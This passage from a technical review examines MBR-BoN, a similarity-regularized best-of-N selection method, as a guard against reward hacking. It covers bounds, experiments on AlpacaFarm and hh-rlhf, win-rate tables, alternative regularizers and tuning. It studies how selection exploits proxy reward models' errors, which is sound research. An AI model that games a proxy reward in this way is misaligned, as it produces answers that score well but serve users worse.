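Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance between human and model answers, because that would require going through every possible text. To get a bound without it, Ichihara and colleagues assume that the model picks uniformly from a list of |D| answers drawn at random from P_human. This replaces the Wasserstein term with one that shrinks as 1/√|D|. They call the assumption a simplification and argue that real models should do better than such a list, which would make the result an informal worst case.

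That argument is open to doubt. The analysis holds the prompt fixed, so D must consist of human answers to that one prompt, and most prompts have few or none. Developers also train chat models on preferences to move the models' answers away from what people typically write.

Even a tight bound would concern typicality and not correctness, since the typical human answer can also be wrong.

### Two limits of MBR-BoN

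The formula for MBR-BoN implies two further limits, by reasoning that goes beyond these papers. One appears when N becomes large. For any given answer y, the proximity score is an average over random samples, so it converges to a fixed value:

$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[U(y, y')\big]$$

This value depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the embedding model, but no longer on the pool. Convergence is fast for a single answer. If its similarities to random samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, then the score from 128 samples is typically off by only about 0.01. For large N, the rule therefore amounts to

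$$\arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \big[ R(x, y) + \beta\, s(y) \big]$$

which is ordinary best-of-N with an altered reward. The term that Huang and colleagues found to grow like √N is still there, with the altered reward's average error in place of the original's. MBR-BoN can postpone reward hacking by making the reward more accurate, but it doesn't remove the mechanism.

The delay can still be long enough to matter. In the earlier example based on Yano and colleagues' model, wrong answers overtook correct ones at about 260 samples. If correct answers have proximity scores 0.1 higher than wrong ones, with no variation within either group, setting β = 5 raises the difference in means from 1 to 1.5 and moves the crossover to about 268,000 samples. If wrong answers score 0.1 higher instead, the difference falls to 0.5 and the crossover comes at about 4 samples.

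The other limit holds for any N. As the previous section showed, a lead of β in proxy reward is enough for an exploit to win in pools without negative cosines. With negative cosines, two proximity scores can differ by up to 2, so an exploit needs a lead of 2β to guarantee a win. The Wasserstein condition also permits error differences of at most 2β, because cosine distance never exceeds 2.

The regularizer is weaker still in a varied pool. Because the proximity score equals u·m, two scores can differ by at most twice the length of m, the average of the pool's vectors. The square of that length is the average similarity over all pairs in the pool. If the average similarity is 0.25, m has length 0.5, and the largest possible shift is β. For a given β, the regularizer therefore has the least influence on open-ended prompts, where answers vary the most.

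### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

Other guarantees limit how much a selection rule can raise an answer's probability, instead of distance in meaning. Best-of-N can multiply that probability by up to N, but a rule with a fixed limit on this factor can use a large pool without increasing its exposure to the reward model's rare errors.

Huang and colleagues do this with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Let R be an answer's proxy reward and η the algorithm's regularization parameter. The algorithm draws N answers and finds a threshold λ at which the average of max(R − λ, 0)/η over those answers equals 1. It then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far R exceeds λ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than roughly 1/η times as likely as it was under the original model.

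Up to constants, the shortfall against a good comparison policy is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \eta\, C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta}$$

where ε and C mean the same as in the bound for best-of-N. N doesn't appear, so the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large pool. With the best η, the shortfall is proportional to ε. Best-of-N, even with the best N, can only guarantee ε^(2/3), which is about 0.046 instead of 0.01 when ε = 0.01.

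*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves a similar result for a simpler rule, which ranks the N answers by proxy reward and returns a random one from the top N/M. This makes any answer at most about M times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. The paper measures the reward model's error by how often it ranks two random answers in the wrong order, and performance by win rate. Under these measures, it constructs cases in which InferenceTimePessimism does arbitrarily worse than the simpler rule.

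Best-of-N returns the earlier one-in-a-thousand exploit 40% of the time at N = 512. With M = 16, the simpler rule returns it about 1.6% of the time, whether N is 512 or 50,000. MBR-BoN would return the exploit as often as best-of-N does if the exploit's lead in proxy reward exceeded 2β. It would never return the exploit if every pool contained an ordinary answer typical enough to outscore it.

A limit on probability requires no embedding model and works even if exploits look exactly like honest answers. But it also applies to good answers, so an excellent answer that appears once in a thousand samples has at most about a 1.6% chance of being returned. The limit offers little protection against common exploits. If a third of all samples share one exploit that outscores everything else, then with M = 16 the top N/M samples will almost always all contain that exploit.

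## Experiments that compare MBR-BoN with plain best-of-N

The theory does not show whether MBR-BoN returns better answers than best-of-N in practice. Jinnai and colleagues ran the first comparison, and Ichihara and colleagues ran a second one with more reward models. In both comparisons, the advantage of MBR-BoN depends heavily on how poor the proxy is.

### Prompts, models and rewards

Jinnai and colleagues took their prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of general instructions like those people give a chatbot, and hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. They treated the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf as separate datasets. They tested on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 from each part of hh-rlhf. For each dataset, they used another 1,000 prompts to choose β at N = 128, then kept that β for every smaller N.

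Two small open models, a version of Mistral 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Dolly, each generated up to 128 answers per prompt. Best-of-N, MBR decoding and MBR-BoN all chose from the same answers, so no method had a better pool than the others. At each step, the models sampled only from the most probable next tokens that together held 90% of the probability. This common setting probably left fewer outliers for the reward models to score than unrestricted sampling would have.

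Jinnai and colleagues used three open reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, as proxies. The gold reward came from Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model that they describe as one of the most accurate available. They measured how well each proxy matched Eurus with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On AlpacaFarm, the correlations were 0.32 for SHP-Large, 0.39 for SHP-XL and 0.40 for OASST. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy and Eurus rank two random answers in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

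### Lower proxy reward, higher gold reward

MBR-BoN's answers had a lower proxy reward than those of best-of-N and, in most settings, a higher gold reward. They also had a higher gold reward than MBR decoding's answers in most settings. Jinnai and colleagues plot these results as curves and give few numbers. They report a similar pattern for smaller N.

The fall in proxy reward was guaranteed because best-of-N already picks the response with the highest proxy reward in the pool, so only the rise in gold reward is evidence that MBR-BoN works.

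To check that the result didn't depend on Eurus, Jinnai and colleagues also used each of the other reward models, and a fourth called PairRM, as the gold model. MBR-BoN beat best-of-N in every combination except those where proxy and gold agreed closely. SHP-Large and SHP-XL, which share a training procedure, had a rank correlation of 0.66. With one of them as proxy and the other as gold, MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. It helped when SHP-Large was the proxy and the gold model was OASST (correlation 0.29) or PairRM (0.20).

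This check also shows how much the result depends on the choice of gold model. The same answers, selected by best-of-N with SHP-Large, leave room for improvement when OASST scores them but almost none when SHP-XL does. But SHP-Large and SHP-XL were trained with the same procedure, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake gets a high score from both.

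### Proxies trained on more or less data

In the tests above, the proxies differ from the gold model in many ways. Jinnai and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with reward models they trained themselves. They trained a gold model with 2.8 billion parameters on all 9,600 preference comparisons in AlpacaFarm's training set, and proxies with 1 billion parameters on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of those comparisons. The proxies' average rank correlations with the gold model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36, respectively.

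MBR-BoN's advantage over best-of-N was largest with many samples and with the proxies that matched the gold model least. With the proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons, the two methods were about equal.

The way MBR-BoN's gain over plain best-of-N depends on N is some of the better evidence that the method works for the intended reason. If it screens out rare exploits, the gain should increase as N grows, whereas a method that just made somewhat better choices overall could help at small N too.

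The result for the best proxy is harder to interpret. Its correlation of 0.36 is no higher than those of SHP-XL and OASST with Eurus, yet the advantage disappeared with this proxy, while Jinnai and colleagues report gains with the other two. This may be because the correlation covers all the answers, while best-of-N depends on the few with the highest scores. Two proxies can rank ordinary answers equally well and still differ in how much they overrate the highest-scoring ones.

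The conditions were also unusually favorable to the proxies, which learned from the same annotations as the gold model, so disagreement between annotators did not make them differ from it. Real preference labels are noisier, and a proxy trained on 4,000 of them might still make errors that MBR-BoN could correct.

### Choosing training data

Selection rules can also supply training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If some preferred answers are exploits, the model learns to produce exploits on other prompts too.

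Jinnai and colleagues used Mistral to generate 128 answers to each of about 9,700 AlpacaFarm instructions and 5,000 prompts from each part of hh-rlhf. They chose the preferred answer with either best-of-N or MBR-BoN and always rejected the answer with the lowest OASST reward, so the training sets differed only in the preferred answers. They then trained Mistral on each set, repeating the training three times, and scored the resulting models with Eurus.

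Models trained on MBR-BoN's choices scored higher than those trained on best-of-N's. Both did much better than models trained on pairs made from only two random answers per prompt. The language model GPT-4o rated answers to 300 test prompts per dataset on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings also favored the models trained with MBR-BoN. Its judgments agreed with Eurus's 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on hh-rlhf.

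Jinnai and colleagues suggest two explanations. MBR-BoN's answers may be better, as the gold rewards indicate. They are also closer to what the model already tends to write, and earlier research found that such data makes preference training more effective. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the second would hold even if the pools contained no exploits. The test used only OASST as the proxy, so it's also unclear whether the benefit would persist with a better reward model.

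### Win rates with five proxies

Ichihara and colleagues give the most detailed numbers. They used the same datasets, the same version of Mistral and 128 answers per prompt, again with Eurus as the gold reward. They added PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B to the three earlier proxies, and these two agreed with Eurus much better than the others.

The experiments measure each method's win rate against best-of-N, counting ties as half a win, so best-of-N itself scores 50%. The table lists the win rates of a random answer, MBR decoding and MBR-BoN, ordered by how well the proxy matched the gold reward.

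| Dataset | Proxy | Rank correlation with gold | Random answer (%) | MBR decoding (%) | MBR-BoN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | **62.2** |
| Harmlessness | SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | **57.1** |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 |
| Helpfulness | PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
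| AlpacaFarm | SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| Harmlessness | PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| Helpfulness | OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 |
| Harmlessness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 |
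| AlpacaFarm | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 |
| Helpfulness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 |

The only large gains, 62.2% and 57.1%, come from harmlessness prompts with the two SHP models as proxies. Their rank correlations with the gold reward on those prompts were 0.09 and 0.14, so their rankings barely agreed with those of Eurus. Developers trained the SHP models to predict which answer people would find more helpful, and this may explain why the models rank answers to harmful requests so poorly.

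With SHP-Large on those prompts, even a random answer did slightly better than best-of-N, at 52.7%, so the sensible response is to replace the reward model. MBR-BoN limits the harm from a bad proxy, which could help someone who doesn't know it's bad. But a developer with enough gold rewards to tune β could also use them to discover that the proxy barely works.

In the other 13 settings, MBR-BoN's win rate ranged from 49.0% to 52.5% and averaged 50.6%. On AlpacaFarm it was never above 50.7%. With RM-Mistral-7B as the proxy it was 49.9% on all three datasets, so the regularizer neither helped nor did noticeable harm. With PairRM on harmlessness it was exactly 50.0% because tuning had picked a β so small that MBR-BoN was practically best-of-N.

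MBR decoding alone lost to best-of-N in 13 of the 15 settings, and it lost by more when the proxy reward model was better. With RM-Mistral-7B as the proxy, its win rate was only 13.0% on AlpacaFarm and 6.1% on helpfulness. So even if choosing by similarity filters out exploits, it can't replace a reasonably good reward model.

MBR decoding did better against best-of-N than a random answer did in all 15 settings, so typical answers seem to be better than average by the gold reward. This makes MBR-BoN's gains harder to interpret, because adding any second signal of quality to a weak proxy could improve the choice, even in a pool without exploits. The win rates can't distinguish this effect from protection against reward hacking. They also come from N = 128 alone, so they don't show whether best-of-N chose better answers at a smaller N.

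### Small gains and sampling error

A different selection of prompts would have produced somewhat different win rates. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error of this sampling is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of prompts. That is about 1.8 percentage points for AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts and 1.6 points for the 1,000 prompts in each part of hh-rlhf. A difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.

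Ties make the standard error smaller, because a prompt on which MBR-BoN and best-of-N return the same answer counts as half a win and adds no variation. If half of the AlpacaFarm prompts were ties, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The published win rates don't include the number of ties, so the standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6 points are upper limits.

By this measure, there is no clear difference between MBR-BoN and plain best-of-N on AlpacaFarm. A win rate of 50.6% on 805 prompts means MBR-BoN won on only 9 or 10 more prompts than it lost. At 49.0%, it lost on about 16 more than it won.

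The gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points with OASST on both parts of hh-rlhf, and with SHP-Large on helpfulness, are small and statistically borderline, though they may well be real. They are 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors if there were no ties, and 1.9 to 2.2 if half of the prompts were ties.

The two largest gains, at about 7.7 and 4.5 standard errors, are far larger than chance would explain. The random answer's 52.7% is only 1.7 standard errors above 50%, which could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that best-of-N with SHP-Large was no better than picking at random, and possibly worse.

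These figures look weaker than the curves from Jinnai and colleagues, who used much of the same material and reported that MBR-BoN won in most settings. Some of the gap may come from the measures used, since Jinnai and colleagues mainly compared gold scores, while a win rate ignores the size of each win. Suppose MBR-BoN changes the answer on 20 of 100 prompts. On 11 of them it avoids a terrible answer and gains 500 points of gold reward, and on 9 it gives up a slightly better one and loses 100 points. The average gold reward rises by 46 points, but the win rate is only 51%, counting each unchanged answer as half a win. A safeguard against rare, serious failures could produce this pattern. The distribution of score differences across prompts would show whether MBR-BoN does, but neither paper reports it in its main results.

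The comparison also gives MBR-BoN an advantage in tuning. Ichihara and colleagues chose β using 1,000 prompts with gold rewards, while best-of-N always used N = 128. A developer could have used those prompts to choose N instead. Where best-of-N performed best at an N below 128, choosing that N would have made it a stronger baseline and might have reduced MBR-BoN's gain.

### Limits of the evidence

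Both papers use a reward model as the gold measure. If Eurus shares a flaw with a proxy, such as scoring confident or well-formatted answers too highly, then an answer that exploits the flaw counts as good and the experiment understates reward hacking. If Eurus favors conventional answers, the experiment overstates the benefit of choosing typical ones. Jinnai and colleagues rotated the gold model, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the result but can't rule out a preference that all the reward models share. Neither paper had humans judge the answers, and Jinnai and colleagues say that a human evaluation would be desirable.

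The language models are also old, with Mistral 7B and Dolly dating from 2023. Ichihara and colleagues repeated some of the tests with two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and report the same overall result with Qwen on AlpacaFarm. All of these models are small by late-2026 standards. The main experiments also used only English prompts and limited answers to 256 tokens.

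It is unclear how newer models would change the results. The win rates suggest that a better reward model leaves less for MBR-BoN to correct. But a more capable language model may write exploits that look more like good answers, which would make the two harder to separate using embeddings.

### Tests by other groups

The two papers are not independent, because Jinnai, Morimura, Ariu and Abe wrote the first and co-wrote the second. Both were peer reviewed. The first appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, and the second, by Ichihara and colleagues, appeared the same year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A limited search found no comparisons of MBR-BoN and best-of-N by other groups in 2025 or 2026.

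Other researchers have discussed MBR-BoN without including it in their main tests. Yu and colleagues call it potentially effective but impractical because the computation it requires grows with N², though using cosine similarity can avoid this growth.

Their own method, caution, comes from a similar idea. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, and caution subtracts the prediction error from the proxy reward. At N = 512, it raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, where best-of-N had fallen to 1.7%, choosing by the combined score reached 11.0%, and choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error reached 22.1%.

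This is independent evidence that penalizing unusual answers can counter reward hacking, from tasks with a definite right answer. As in the harmlessness results, the reward model was poor, so the penalty had much to correct. But caution measures how unfamiliar an answer is relative to training examples from many prompts, whereas MBR-BoN measures how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt. An answer in the wrong format could score as unfamiliar under caution even if half of the pool had the same fault.

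Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, mention MBR-BoN as one of several methods that change how the answer is chosen. They leave best-of-N as it is and estimate the best N from logged answers, with one observed reward per prompt. Using a version of OASST to select among up to 512 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, they found that accuracy rose and then fell as N increased for three language models. That would be a good setting for an independent test of MBR-BoN against best-of-N at its estimated best N.

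Other groups have tried to make selection depend less on the single highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, which picks an answer at random but favors those with high scores, and derives conditions for when stronger selection starts to reduce true reward. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that soft selection among 75 candidates reduced reward hacking only modestly, and that no single setting was best on both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

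*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) is closer to MBR decoding. Its method converts each final answer into a vector and picks the answer nearest a center of the pool. If all answers have equal weight and the center is their mean, it chooses the same answer as MBR decoding with cosine similarity. The other versions weight answers by their frequency, their similarity to the rest or their probability under the language model. None of these weights comes from a reward model, so the method replaces best-of-N's proxy rather than correcting it.

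## Is similarity what helps? Tests of other regularizers

MBR-BoN's gains over best-of-N might not come from similarity. Almost any second term added to the proxy reward makes the choice depend less on extreme scores, and that alone might help. One test is to replace the proximity score with a term that doesn't compare answers. Jinnai and colleagues tried the probability of each answer, and Ichihara and colleagues also tried its length.

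### Penalizing improbable answers

The KL version penalizes an answer for its KL divergence from the reference policy. For the rule "always output y", that divergence is just −log π_ref(y | x), a measure of how improbable the language model finds that exact text. The rule is therefore

$$y_{\text{KL}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \big[ R(x, y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

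With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and with a very large β it returns the most probable answer in the pool.

Jinnai and colleagues call its improvement over best-of-N marginal. Ichihara and colleagues found no improvement in any of their 15 settings. The table gives percentage win rates against best-of-N, ordered from the least to the most accurate proxy. It also includes the length rule and two randomized rules, discussed below.

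| Dataset | Proxy | MBR-BoN | Length rule | KL rule | Randomized Wasserstein | Randomized KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SHP-Large | 62.2 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| Harmlessness | SHP-XL | 57.1 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 49.8 | 37.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-Large | 50.2 | 50.3 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | PairRM | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| Helpfulness | PairRM | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.3 |
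| AlpacaFarm | SHP-XL | 49.0 | 50.2 | 26.2 | 49.5 | 18.7 |
| Harmlessness | PairRM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 52.1 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-Large | 52.4 | 49.9 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | OASST | 50.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 12.6 |
| Helpfulness | OASST | 52.5 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 13.4 |
| Helpfulness | SHP-XL | 50.1 | 50.8 | 13.9 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
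| Harmlessness | RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 5.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 4.7 |
| Helpfulness | RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

With the two SHP models as proxies, the KL rule did worse than picking an answer at random in all six settings. Its lowest win rate was 13.9%.

The lowest win rates are partly due to the tuning. In every setting, the tuned β was 0.0001, the smallest value that Ichihara and colleagues tried. Setting β = 0 would have scored exactly 50%. A win rate of 13.9% means that the rule lost on at least 72% of the prompts, so even the smallest β was much too large for SHP-XL's scores. With PairRM, the same β made no difference to the win rate. No tested weight on probability helped, but trying smaller values would have avoided the worst losses.

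### Why probability is a poor substitute for similarity

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are negative, so every additional token lowers the total. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of about −35 and a 250-token answer about −173. With β = 0.01, the short answer gets a reward advantage of 1.4 points, regardless of its content.

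Ichihara and colleagues found that longer answers tended to be less probable, with correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between probability and length. The correlation between probability and gold reward was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, −0.10 on helpfulness and 0.09 on harmlessness. The KL rule therefore mostly favors short answers, which the gold model didn't generally rate higher.

Probability also doesn't indicate how typical an answer is. Jinnai and colleagues found that it was almost unrelated to an answer's distance from the pool's center, which the proximity score tracked closely. The proximity score also tracked this distance closely on hh-rlhf, but less closely in German-to-English translation with COMET (correlations of −0.39 to −0.67).

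Log-probability measures only the exact string, so any single wording of a long answer is very improbable, even if most of the pool makes the same point. The proximity score also rises when the pool contains paraphrases of the answer.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, point to a further problem. The pool already comes from the reference policy, so probable answers have had more chances to appear in it. Suppose a rule picks from the pool at random, with weights proportional to the exponential of R + β log π_ref. For a large pool, this approximates sampling from

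$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}\, e^{R(x, y)}$$

Raising π_ref to a power above 1 is the same as lowering its temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely texts. So the extra term moves the choice toward the reference policy's most probable outputs rather than keeping it near that policy's usual behavior. In long-form generation, the most probable outputs tend to be short.

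Probability can work well as a regularizer when all answers have the same length. Wang and colleagues gave multiple-choice science questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, and restricted its answers to a single letter. They paired it with an artificial reward model that favored wrong answers at a chosen rate, and tuned the weights of the two on 200 labeled questions. The combination generally beat either model alone. As the reward model got worse, the combination's accuracy fell only to about 63% to 66%, roughly the language model's own level.

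For one-letter answers, if U is 1 when two letters match and 0 otherwise, an answer's proximity score in a large pool equals its probability. The experiment therefore supports favoring common answers where "common" has a clear meaning, but it doesn't test whether embeddings can identify common answers in longer text.

For the GSM8K word problems, Wang and colleagues used no reward model. They scored each answer with a weighted combination of its log-probabilities under four small language models, each divided by the number of tokens to remove the length effect. With answers from Gemma-3-1B, average accuracy rose from 43.7% for a random sample to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best untuned score. Most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four (33.9, against 10.2 for Qwen3-0.6B and −0.04 for Gemma). The gain therefore came from the probabilities that better models assigned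 to the answers, and hardly at all from Gemma's own. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers, however, its own probability got as much weight as Phi's.

### Penalizing short answers

Having seen that probability favors short answers, Ichihara and colleagues tried a rule that does the opposite. It ignores everything about an answer except its proxy reward and its number of tokens, |y|:

$$y_{\text{length}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \left[ R(x, y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \right]$$

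The penalty falls quickly with length. At β = 20, the tuned value with OASST on all three datasets, a 10-token answer loses 2 points, a 50-token answer loses 0.4 and a 250-token answer loses 0.08. The rule mostly screens out very short answers and barely distinguishes among long ones.

The rule matched or beat best-of-N in 14 of the 15 settings and scored 49.9% in the other. Its win rate was higher than MBR-BoN's in nine settings, the same in one and lower in five. It doesn't use an embedding model or compare answers with each other. Ichihara and colleagues derive the rule by rewarding distance from a distribution that favors short texts, so any gain can't come from staying close to the reference policy, the usual explanation for why MBR-BoN works.

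The table is only weak evidence that similarity adds little and that a crude correction to the reward works about as well. In most settings neither rule changed the result much, so the two would look alike even if they worked in different ways. Without the harmlessness results for the SHP models, the length rule averaged 50.8% and MBR-BoN 50.6%.

Similarity did better than length in the two settings where best-of-N left the most room for improvement. MBR-BoN's win rate was 62.2% against 54.8% with SHP-Large, and 57.1% against 54.2% with SHP-XL. If the two win rates were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.2 points, so the 7.4-point lead is hard to attribute to chance, but the 2.9-point lead could be chance. Similarity therefore probably contributed something that length didn't, at least with SHP-Large, a very poor proxy.

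The length rule may instead win because Eurus, the gold model, also scores longer answers higher. Over all answers, the correlation between length and gold reward was only 0.07 to 0.11. Among the five answers that OASST scored highest, it was 0.24 to 0.28, and the length rule gained 2.0 to 2.7 points with that proxy. But this doesn't explain the rule's largest gains, which were for harmlessness with the SHP models, where the correlation among the top five was just 0.10 and 0.13. A rule that mainly removes very short answers could still help there, since a correlation across all lengths may not reflect a problem confined to the shortest ones.

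With a limit of 256 tokens, longer answers may be more complete, so a preference for them isn't necessarily an error. Only human ratings or a check of correctness could show whether Eurus's scores reflect completeness or a bias toward length. On tasks with a right answer, longer is often not better. In examples from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a detailed but wrong solution to one word problem first out of 1,000, and a short, correct solution to another problem 976th. A penalty for short answers would not fix such mistakes and could make them worse.

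Neither paper reports how length correlates with the proximity score. Very short answers may well have unusual embeddings. If so, MBR-BoN would reject many of the same answers as the length rule, and part of its gain would also be due to length.

An ablation by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence that the kind of penalty matters. Their method, caution, penalizes unfamiliar answers using the reward model's features. They compared this penalty with one computed in the same way from the features of a randomly initialized network. On GSM8K at N = 512, the reward model alone reached 71.2%. At the best of the tested weights, the penalty based on random features raised this to 74.9%, and the one based on the reward model's features raised it to 81.0%. A fairly uninformative penalty therefore gave some of the benefit, but most of it depended on using the reward model's features. However, the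 ablation tested a penalty on unfamiliar answers, not on answers that differ from the rest of their pool.

### The randomized versions

The randomized rules have the theoretical guarantees, but in the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues neither did better overall than its deterministic counterpart.

The randomized Wasserstein rule scored between 49.5% and 51.2% in every setting, practically the same as best-of-N. In the setting where MBR-BoN scored 62.2%, the randomized rule scored 51.2%. Tuning often made β very small, as low as 0.0001, and with such a small penalty the rule nearly always picks the answer with the highest proxy reward.

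The randomized KL rule did far worse. Its win rates ranged from 1.4% to 42.3% and were below those of a random answer in 10 of the 15 settings. Ichihara and colleagues suspect that the reward errors were larger than the theorem allows and that probability was only weakly related to reward. Another likely cause is the double counting that Wang and colleagues correct for, since the rule samples answers according to their probability and then weights them by that probability again.

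These results are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. As β approaches zero, the randomized KL rule should behave almost the same as the deterministic one, which scored 47.7% with OASST on AlpacaFarm at β = 0.0001. But the tuned randomized rule, with β = 20, scored only 12.6% there. The code may have scaled β differently from the formula, so these win rates are weak evidence about KL regularization.

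### Drawing fewer answers

The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to use a smaller N. This requires no embedding model or second score, but Jinnai and colleagues point out that it gives up some of the improvement from sampling more.

Choosing N need not be difficult if enough true rewards are available. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy and true rewards to find that point. HedgeTune can also keep N fixed and tune how strongly soft best-of-N favors high proxy rewards.

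Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is a strong baseline. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, with the best N it mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism in practice, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer samples.

Yu and colleagues' results show how much this baseline can change a comparison. At N = 512, adding caution to the reward improved accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. If each method uses its own best N, the gains shrink to 3.3, 0.8 and 1.2 points, and only the GSM8K gain is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. On the other two datasets, plain best-of-N at its best N beat the combined score at N = 512. Each best N was picked using the test results, so a developer who had to estimate N beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

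MBR-BoN's advantage might shrink in the same way, since neither Jinnai and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues tuned N and β on the same labels.

### An experiment that would isolate similarity

A fair test would use the same pools and the same labeled tuning prompts for every rule. It should include best-of-N with a tuned N, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature, the length rule, a KL rule with log-probability per token, and MBR-BoN. The tuning range for each rule should include a setting that reproduces best-of-N, so that no rule loses merely because its smallest β was too large.

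The most informative control would be MBR-BoN with shuffled proximity scores. The experimenter would group answers of similar length within each pool and randomly reassign the scores inside each group. This keeps the size and spread of the regularizer, and most of its relation to length, but breaks the link between an answer's score and its content. If the original did clearly better than the shuffled version, the gain would come from the content that the embedding captures. Equal performance would mean that it comes from length or from weakening the reward's influence.

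The gold measure should not reward length for its own sake, so the test should use correctness checks where possible and human comparisons of answers of similar length elsewhere. The experimenter should also record the proxy and gold rewards of each answer that MBR-BoN rejects in favor of another. If similarity works by excluding exploits, the gains should be concentrated on prompts where the rejected answer had a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. If the gains are spread evenly, the proximity score is probably a general sign of quality. Most of this requires only rescoring stored answers, which takes less compute than generating them.

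## Setting the regularization strength

No single value of β in MBR-BoN suits every reward model, because β converts similarity into points of reward and reward models use very different scales. Jinnai and colleagues report average Eurus scores from 433 to 1,557, depending on the dataset, for models trained on pairs of random answers. If Eurus served as the proxy, a β of 1 could change the difference between two answers' scores by at most 2 points, which would hardly ever affect the choice. With a reward model that scores answers from 0 to 1, the same β could decide most choices.

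The embedding model affects the scale too, since β has to be larger when all the proximity scores in a pool are close together.

### The values that tuning selected

Jinnai and colleagues tried 23 values of β, from 0.000001 to 20, and kept the one that performed best on the tuning prompts. For the two SHP proxies, the selected values ranged from 0.05 to 2, depending on the dataset. For OASST, the selected value was 20 on all three datasets.

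The most likely reason for this gap is that the proxies score on different scales, though Jinnai and colleagues don't state the range of each proxy's scores. The proxies' accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because on AlpacaFarm SHP-XL and OASST agreed with Eurus about equally well (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.40) but had β values of 0.5 and 20.

Ichihara and colleagues tuned β again with five proxies. The table lists their values, with each proxy's rank correlation with Eurus in parentheses.

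| Proxy | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.5 (0.29) | 1 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.38) |
| SHP-XL | 0.5 (0.35) | 1 (0.14) | 0.1 (0.50) |
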